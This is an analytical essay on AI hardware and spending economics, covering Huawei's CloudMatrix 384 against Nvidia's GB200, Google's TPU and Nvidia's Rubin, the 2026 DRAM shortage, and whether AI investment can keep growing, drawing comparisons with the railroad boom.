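Huawei can't legally use TSMC's newest manufacturing, so it tried to make up for weaker chips with a bigger system. Its CloudMatrix 384 spreads 384 Ascend 910C processors over 12 racks, with four more racks of switches to connect them. The table combines figures from Patel and colleagues with the throughput of Nvidia's rack from TechRadar's *No Nvidia?*. A petaflop is a quadrillion calculations a second, here at 16-bit precision.

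| | GB200 NVL72 | CloudMatrix 384 | Huawei ÷ Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processors | 72 | 384 | 5.3 |
| Peak throughput | 180 petaflops | 300 petaflops | 1.7 |
| Throughput per processor | 2.5 petaflops | 0.78 petaflops | 0.31 |
| Power used | | | 4.1 |
| Power per unit of computing | | | 2.5 |

Huawei's system has more than five times as many processors, each less than a third as fast, and is about two-thirds faster overall. It also has 3.6 times the memory. The last row is 4.1 divided by 1.67. The article's subtitle gives 2.6 times less computing per watt, and Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* gives 2.3, so Huawei's system does roughly two and a half times less computing per watt. All these figures compare theoretical peaks, which neither company's customers reach in practice.

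Part of the energy powers the system's 6,912 optical transceivers, or 18 for every processor, which it uses because its links stretch across many racks. The design is close to the one Nvidia rejected in 2022. The article argues that the tradeoff suits China, which has plenty of electricity but too few good chips.

Huawei's higher power use may add relatively little to the cost of a system. If Nvidia's rack draws 120 kilowatts, Huawei's hardware needs about 295 for the same peak throughput. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the extra 175 kilowatts cost about $123,000 a year, while systems like these cost millions of dollars to buy. The extra power use matters much more where a data center can't get more power, because the operator then has to accept less computing.

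CloudMatrix supports O'Laughlin's claim that a system's design can compensate for weaker chips, but it doesn't show that a company can do without advanced manufacturing. According to the article, TSMC made most of Huawei's processors on its 7nm process, and Huawei bought them through another company. The HBM came from South Korea.

### Google's TPU and Nvidia's Rubin

Google's alternative to Nvidia's GPUs is the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU). In February 2026, O'Laughlin told Latent Space that the seventh generation, Ironwood, had the best total cost of ownership "by a meaningful amount". Total cost of ownership adds power, buildings and upkeep to the purchase price. He presented the claim about Ironwood as SemiAnalysis's expectation, because the firm's public benchmark didn't yet include TPUs.

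O'Laughlin's explanation had as much to do with reliability as with speed. Google had built a stable system that could train large models, and he thought the GB200 would have beaten Ironwood easily if it had worked on time. He expected Rubin to close the gap, mainly because it would use newer memory, HBM4. He didn't think Google's eighth generation would compete as well with Rubin.

HBM4 doubles the data wires per stack to 2,048. A Rubin package has eight stacks, so at 6.4 gigabits a second per wire it could read 8 × 2,048 × 6.4 ÷ 8 ≈ 13,100 gigabytes a second. The B300 reads 8,000 and Ironwood about 7,400. The GTC article that gives the 6.4 figure also lists Rubin's total as 20,500, which would require about 10 gigabits a second per wire. Even the lower total is a large advantage when memory speed limits how fast a model generates text.

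Nvidia announced in 2026 that Rubin was in full production and would ship in the second half of the year. It promised up to ten times Blackwell's performance per watt when running models, a tenth of the cost per token, and up to four times the performance in training. If Rubin achieves even a good part of that, O'Laughlin was probably right. But Nvidia made these claims before shipping the product, and it compared Rubin with its own previous generation rather than with a TPU. Nvidia's huge sales in the autumn of 2026 don't prove him right either, because he had said that limited manufacturing capacity at TSMC would keep customers from getting all the TPUs they wanted. Confirming his forecast would require measuring the cost per token for the same model on both systems.

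### Can engineers repeat these gains?

Many of these improvements work only once. After going from 16-bit to four-bit numbers, engineers can halve the size only twice more before they reach a single bit. Nvidia can't remove the same 64-bit circuits again, and a data center can switch from air to liquid cooling only once. Linking 72 GPUs instead of eight helped so much partly because eight had been too few for the largest models. Linking 576 should help less once a model and its caches fit comfortably.

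Moore's law also depended on changes that manufacturers could make only once, such as standing transistors up like fins or adopting EUV lithography, and it continued because engineers kept finding new ones. Gains from computer systems might continue in the same way. The next change may be optical links between racks that work as a single processor. SemiAnalysis (2026) reports that Nvidia plans to introduce co-packaged optics for this purpose with its NVL576 and NVL1152 systems. Larger models and longer documents could also make bigger groups of chips worthwhile again.

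This reply gives reason to think further progress is likely, but not to expect another 35-fold fall in cost. In his essay, O'Laughlin promised only "at least a generation" of improvement from the technology available in 2024. The later steps may also cost more. Linking eight racks requires the optical parts that he wanted to put off for as long as possible, and doubling the silicon in a package means paying for twice as much silicon.

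Chip designers are still paying for smaller transistors. In its recap of Nvidia's 2026 conference, SemiAnalysis notes that all the leading AI chips were moving to 3nm-class processes that year, leaving chips on older processes much further behind. Rivals can copy a rack design, but with less efficient chips they will get less computing from the same amount of power.

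## What does this mean for the cost of AI, and can the spending last?

AI chips keep getting more expensive, but a given level of AI ability keeps getting cheaper. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) collected past and present prices for running language models on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming, and found that the price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of five to ten each year.

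Better hardware explains part of this. According to Epoch AI (2026), a research group that tracks AI progress, the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49 percent more performance each year since 2023. Chip prices have risen, but performance has risen faster. Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016, after inflation, and Epoch AI credits it with roughly 200 times the performance. Each dollar buys about 37 times as much computing.

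Better algorithms explain more of the fall in prices than better hardware does. After removing hardware gains and the effects of competition, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that running a model of a given ability takes about a third as much computing each year as the year before. For training, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) cites a similar Epoch AI estimate that the computing needed to reach a set standard halves about every eight months, a factor of 2.8 a year. A threefold gain from algorithms and a 1.49-fold gain from hardware multiply to about 4.5, close to the low end of the observed fall in prices. Competition among sellers could account for the rest.

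Total spending has risen anyway. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If a dollar buys 1.49 times as much computing power each year as it did the year before, spending on those chips must be growing about 1.7-fold a year.

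### What did DeepSeek's $6 million pay for?

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek alarmed investors with a strong model that had supposedly cost $6 million to train. If good models were that cheap, perhaps the industry had bought far too many chips. O'Laughlin and three co-authors replied in *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025).

They argued that the $6 million covered only the GPU time for the main training run and left out salaries, failed experiments, the development of new methods and the cost of owning the hardware. They put DeepSeek's total spending on servers at about $1.6 billion. DeepSeek shared its chips with the hedge fund that founded it and used them for research, trading and serving customers, so that total isn't the cost of one model either. Repeating a run whose design is already known would cost roughly $6 million, but a company that wants to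 discover the design needs a budget closer to $1.6 billion.

The article treats falling prices as normal and says the price of running a model as good as GPT-3 had fallen 1,200-fold. If that took the four and a half years since GPT-3's release, the price fell nearly fivefold a year, in line with Gundlach's range. The article also suggests that DeepSeek may have been selling at cost to win customers, in which case its low prices would partly reflect a thin margin.

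They expected cheaper models to increase the demand for chips. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, in which making a resource cheaper to use can increase its total consumption. They thought commentators overused the idea but that it was closer to the truth than predictions of a glut, and they cited rising rental prices for Nvidia's H100. Epoch AI's later spending figures are consistent with their view.

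### The memory shortage

Memory prices rose far more in 2026 than TSMC's wafer prices. O'Laughlin, speaking to Latent Space that February, traced the increase to the previous memory slump, which he compared with the one in 1996. Memory makers were losing cash, so they stopped building clean rooms, the dust-free halls where they make chips. A clean room takes about two years to build, so manufacturers had no new space ready when AI companies suddenly wanted much more memory.

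HBM made the shortage worse. O'Laughlin said that a bit of HBM takes three to four times as much factory capacity as a bit of ordinary DRAM, partly because more of the output is faulty. If factories that could make 100 units of ordinary DRAM moved 20 percent of their capacity to HBM, at four times the capacity per unit, they would make 80 units of ordinary DRAM and 5 of HBM. Total memory output would fall by 15 percent, and the supply of ordinary DRAM would fall by 20 percent.

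The slowing of Moore's law also affects the supply of memory. Patel, Wang and Xie (2026) explain in *Memory Mania* that DRAM makers once increased density about a hundredfold in a decade, but only about twofold in the last one. They used to meet much of the growth in demand by shrinking memory cells, but now they depend more on new factories. Shrinking still helps somewhat. Samsung's newest process gets about 70 percent more bits from a wafer than its 1a process, once yields match.

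O'Laughlin thought AI companies might ration memory by limiting context windows, the amount of text a model can consider at once, because long ones need a lot of memory. His interviewer said the largest windows had been stuck at about a million tokens for two years and might stay there for another five or ten. O'Laughlin thought this was probably right, although he expected memory supply to catch up eventually. He imagined free users getting perhaps a thousand tokens, while a million would cost a hundred times more.

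Software could loosen this limit a good deal. According to *DeepSeek Debates*, DeepSeek's attention method cuts the KV cache for each request by about 93.3 percent. The same memory could then hold about 15 times as much text.

### What memory prices did next

O'Laughlin told Latent Space that DRAM prices could double again, and that this would start to destroy demand. Prices were already climbing quickly. Earlier that month, TrendForce's *1Q26 Memory Price Outlook Sharply Upgraded as QoQ Increases Hit Record Highs* (2026) had forecast that ordinary DRAM contract prices would rise 90 to 95 percent in the first quarter.

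Memory prices did roughly double again. According to TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*, worldwide DRAM revenue rose from $97 billion in the first quarter to just under $200 billion in the third, while shipments hardly grew. The price of a standard 16-gigabit chip rose from $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 by September 2026.

Demand fell too, but mostly in phones and PCs, which O'Laughlin hadn't emphasized and whose shipments dropped about 20 percent. The big cloud companies kept spending, though he had expected them to buy a little less. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) projected that their capital expenditure would rise 98 percent in 2026 and another 50 percent in 2027.

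Much of that money pays for higher prices. TrendForce estimated that memory, including flash storage, would take 47 percent of the cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68 percent in 2027. On this forecast, their total capital spending would rise 50 percent in 2027, while the part that goes to processors, buildings and everything else besides memory would fall about 9 percent. Rising capital spending is therefore a poor measure of how much computing the companies are adding.

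O'Laughlin's explanation based on HBM fits the start of the shortage better than its later stages. TechRadar reports that HBM's share of DRAM revenue fell in the third quarter because sales of ordinary DRAM grew even faster. AI agents, which carry out tasks by using other software, need many general-purpose servers with ordinary DRAM. The same article quotes an analyst who put ordinary DRAM at about $2 a gigabit and the newest HBM on its way to $4. If a gigabit of HBM takes as much capacity as four gigabits of ordinary DRAM, the capacity that makes $4 of HBM could make $8 of ordinary DRAM. This ignores long-term contracts, but at those prices manufacturers have a reason to move capacity back to ordinary DRAM.

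Old memory also became valuable, as O'Laughlin had expected when he predicted that data centers would pool used DDR4 chips. An 8-gigabit DDR4 chip reached $27.50 in October, or $3.44 a gigabit, while the newer 16-gigabit chip was $3.00 a gigabit in September. The DDR4 price may have risen because manufacturers were making less of it, so the increase isn't proof that data centers were reusing old chips.

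By late 2026 DRAM prices were still rising, but more slowly. EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) gives a forecast of 10 to 15 percent price growth for the fourth quarter, falling to between zero and 5 percent by the second half of 2027. Buyers still couldn't get enough DRAM, and Han (2026), in *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%*, reported that industry sources expected leading manufacturers to cut supply by 30 to 50 percent for two or three quarters.

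Earlier memory booms ended within a year or two. According to *Memory Mania*, manufacturers announced about 50 new factories in 1995 and 1996, and prices then fell by more than 60 percent. O'Laughlin said buyers could cause a similar fall. During a shortage they order two or three times what they need, and manufacturers mistake the extra orders for real demand. If delays in getting electricity hold up their data centers, the buyers can cancel those orders and wait. TrendForce's *DRAM Market Bulletin* (2026) noted in July that all three large manufacturers had new factories coming online.

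### How long can spending grow?

O'Laughlin told Latent Space that supply and demand for AI computing will cross one day, but that nobody knows when. He thought it would be intellectually dishonest to say that spending will rise forever.

Coding agents changed O'Laughlin's view of demand. After using Anthropic's Claude Code for financial research, he estimated that AI was easily worth $20,000 to $30,000 a year to him, and he said it was the first time demand had seemed to rise so much. He is an unusually keen user, and his firm sells research about this industry. If 40 million people each paid $25,000 a year, they would bring in $1 trillion. That is roughly what Patel estimated the whole supply chain would spend in 2026, in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*.

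O'Laughlin compares the AI boom to that of the American railroads, which he wrote about in *Lessons from History* (2025). Railroads were transformative, but many of their investors lost everything. Construction fell 78 percent between 1872 and 1875, and half of all railroad bonds defaulted between 1873 and 1879. Then investors financed an even larger expansion. By 1893 the country had five transcontinental railroads, though he judges that demand could barely support two. He therefore expects several booms and busts in AI too, over a shorter period, and is confident that some companies will go bankrupt.

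In the interview, O'Laughlin gave three different figures for spending during the railroad boom as a share of the economy. He first recalled "high single digits" for about ten years, then said 4.8 percent, then 4.5. *Lessons from History* also gives 4.8 percent, for 1880–84, and Fortune (2026) puts the peak of an earlier boom, in the 1870s, at nearly 5 percent. Neither source supports "high single digits."

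The essay also appears to make an arithmetic mistake. It converts 4.8 percent of the economy into $1.4 trillion in today's money and spreads this over five years, giving $280 billion a year. But $1.4 trillion is 4.8 percent of about $29 trillion, which is annual US output, so the equivalent of the railroad boom is about $1.4 trillion every year. O'Laughlin's figure for AI spending in 2025, $400 billion to $500 billion, is about a third of that, so he was wrong to say two months later that AI had already reached the railroads' level. Patel's $1 trillion for 2026 is much closer, although it includes spending outside the United States.

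The investor Paul Kedrosky, quoted in Willison (2025), objects that data centers wear out quickly. After the crash of 1873, the railroad track remained, and new owners bought it cheaply and made fortunes. AI chips lose their value much sooner, so a crash would leave less behind.

Patel partly answered this with figures for the H100. He said that owning one costs about $1.40 an hour if the owner spreads the cost over five years, and that some AI companies had recently agreed to pay up to $2.40 an hour for chips already about two years old. Newer models let the same chip do more valuable work, but old chips have also kept their value because of the shortage. If Nvidia could supply unlimited newer chips, he said, an H100 would rent for only $1 an hour, and later 70 cents, so owners would lose money.

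These rental prices may also be a better warning sign than the one O'Laughlin proposes. *Lessons from History* says a price war among AI companies would probably mean they had overbuilt. Since the price of a given level of AI ability already falls five- to tenfold a year, a price war would be hard to recognize at first. But rents on existing chips should fall quickly if data centers start to sit idle.

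Debt will affect how bad a bust becomes. In the panic of 1893, the Great Northern survived intact because it had borrowed little, while several of its rivals failed. O'Laughlin thought in December 2025 that Oracle was the only company borrowing heavily for AI. Fortune says that "until recently" investors had taken comfort from the big technology companies' ability to pay out of profits. O'Laughlin cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that these companies could raise about $6 trillion if they reinvested all their spare cash, borrowed modestly and also used off-balance-sheet financing. He wasn't sure that financial markets could handle fundraising on that scale. The whole US corporate bond market is worth about $11.4 trillion.

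### Will progress slow late in the decade?

O'Laughlin's work has also come up in debates about forecasting AI itself. In an online forum, one reader argued that a model for predicting transformative AI (AI that changes the economy as much as the industrial revolution did) assumed the cost of computing would fall too much. The reader expected improvement to slow considerably toward the end of the 2020s, because memory and logic were getting harder to shrink and few new technologies seemed likely to make transistors much cheaper. Someone replied that shrinking transistors isn't the only way to get more computing for the same money. The first reader accepted that the argument had gaps and offered O'Laughlin's *The Rising Tide of Semiconductor Cost* as a fuller case, adding that it was only a small step from the cost of transistors to the cost of computing.

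That inference is weaker than it looked, because performance per dollar has grown 49 percent a year since 2023 even though the old decline in transistor costs had ended. The reader's premise was also open to dispute. SemiAnalysis' *The Memory Wall* said in 2024 that cost per transistor was still falling at 3nm and 2nm, although later reports of 2nm wafer prices suggest otherwise. The forecast could still prove right, since the system-level improvements that replaced cheaper transistors may run out. If hardware stopped improving, spending would have to grow 2.5-fold a year instead of 1.7-fold to maintain the present growth in computing. After three years, spending would be about 16 times its starting level instead of 5 times.

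Patel expects a limit at about the same time, but for a different reason. In his March 2026 interview, he argued that the supply of ASML's lithography machines will be the main constraint on AI computing by 2030. He doesn't think electricity will hold back the United States. The constraint has already changed at least once. Epoch AI found that packaging and HBM limited the output of AI chips in 2025, while the supply of the chips that do the calculating did not. By March 2026, *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) was describing a shortage of 3nm wafers as well as memory.

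Three months before Patel's interview, O'Laughlin wrote that the most visible constraint was capital. Patel's account shows why this seemed reasonable. He said that for about four months, suppliers refused to sign contracts with OpenAI because they doubted it could pay, but they changed their minds after it raised $110 billion. Patel thought Anthropic now had the opposite problem, because it had bought cautiously to avoid bankruptcy and then its revenue grew so fast that it had to look for computing capacity at short notice and at higher prices.

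Shortages of machines and money can also make each other worse. When factories can't produce more, extra spending raises prices instead of output. In the third quarter of 2026, DRAM revenue was 369 percent higher than a year earlier, while shipments had risen only about 4 percent. Buyers then need more capital to get the same computing power, so the physical limits Patel describes could cause the financing trouble O'Laughlin fears.
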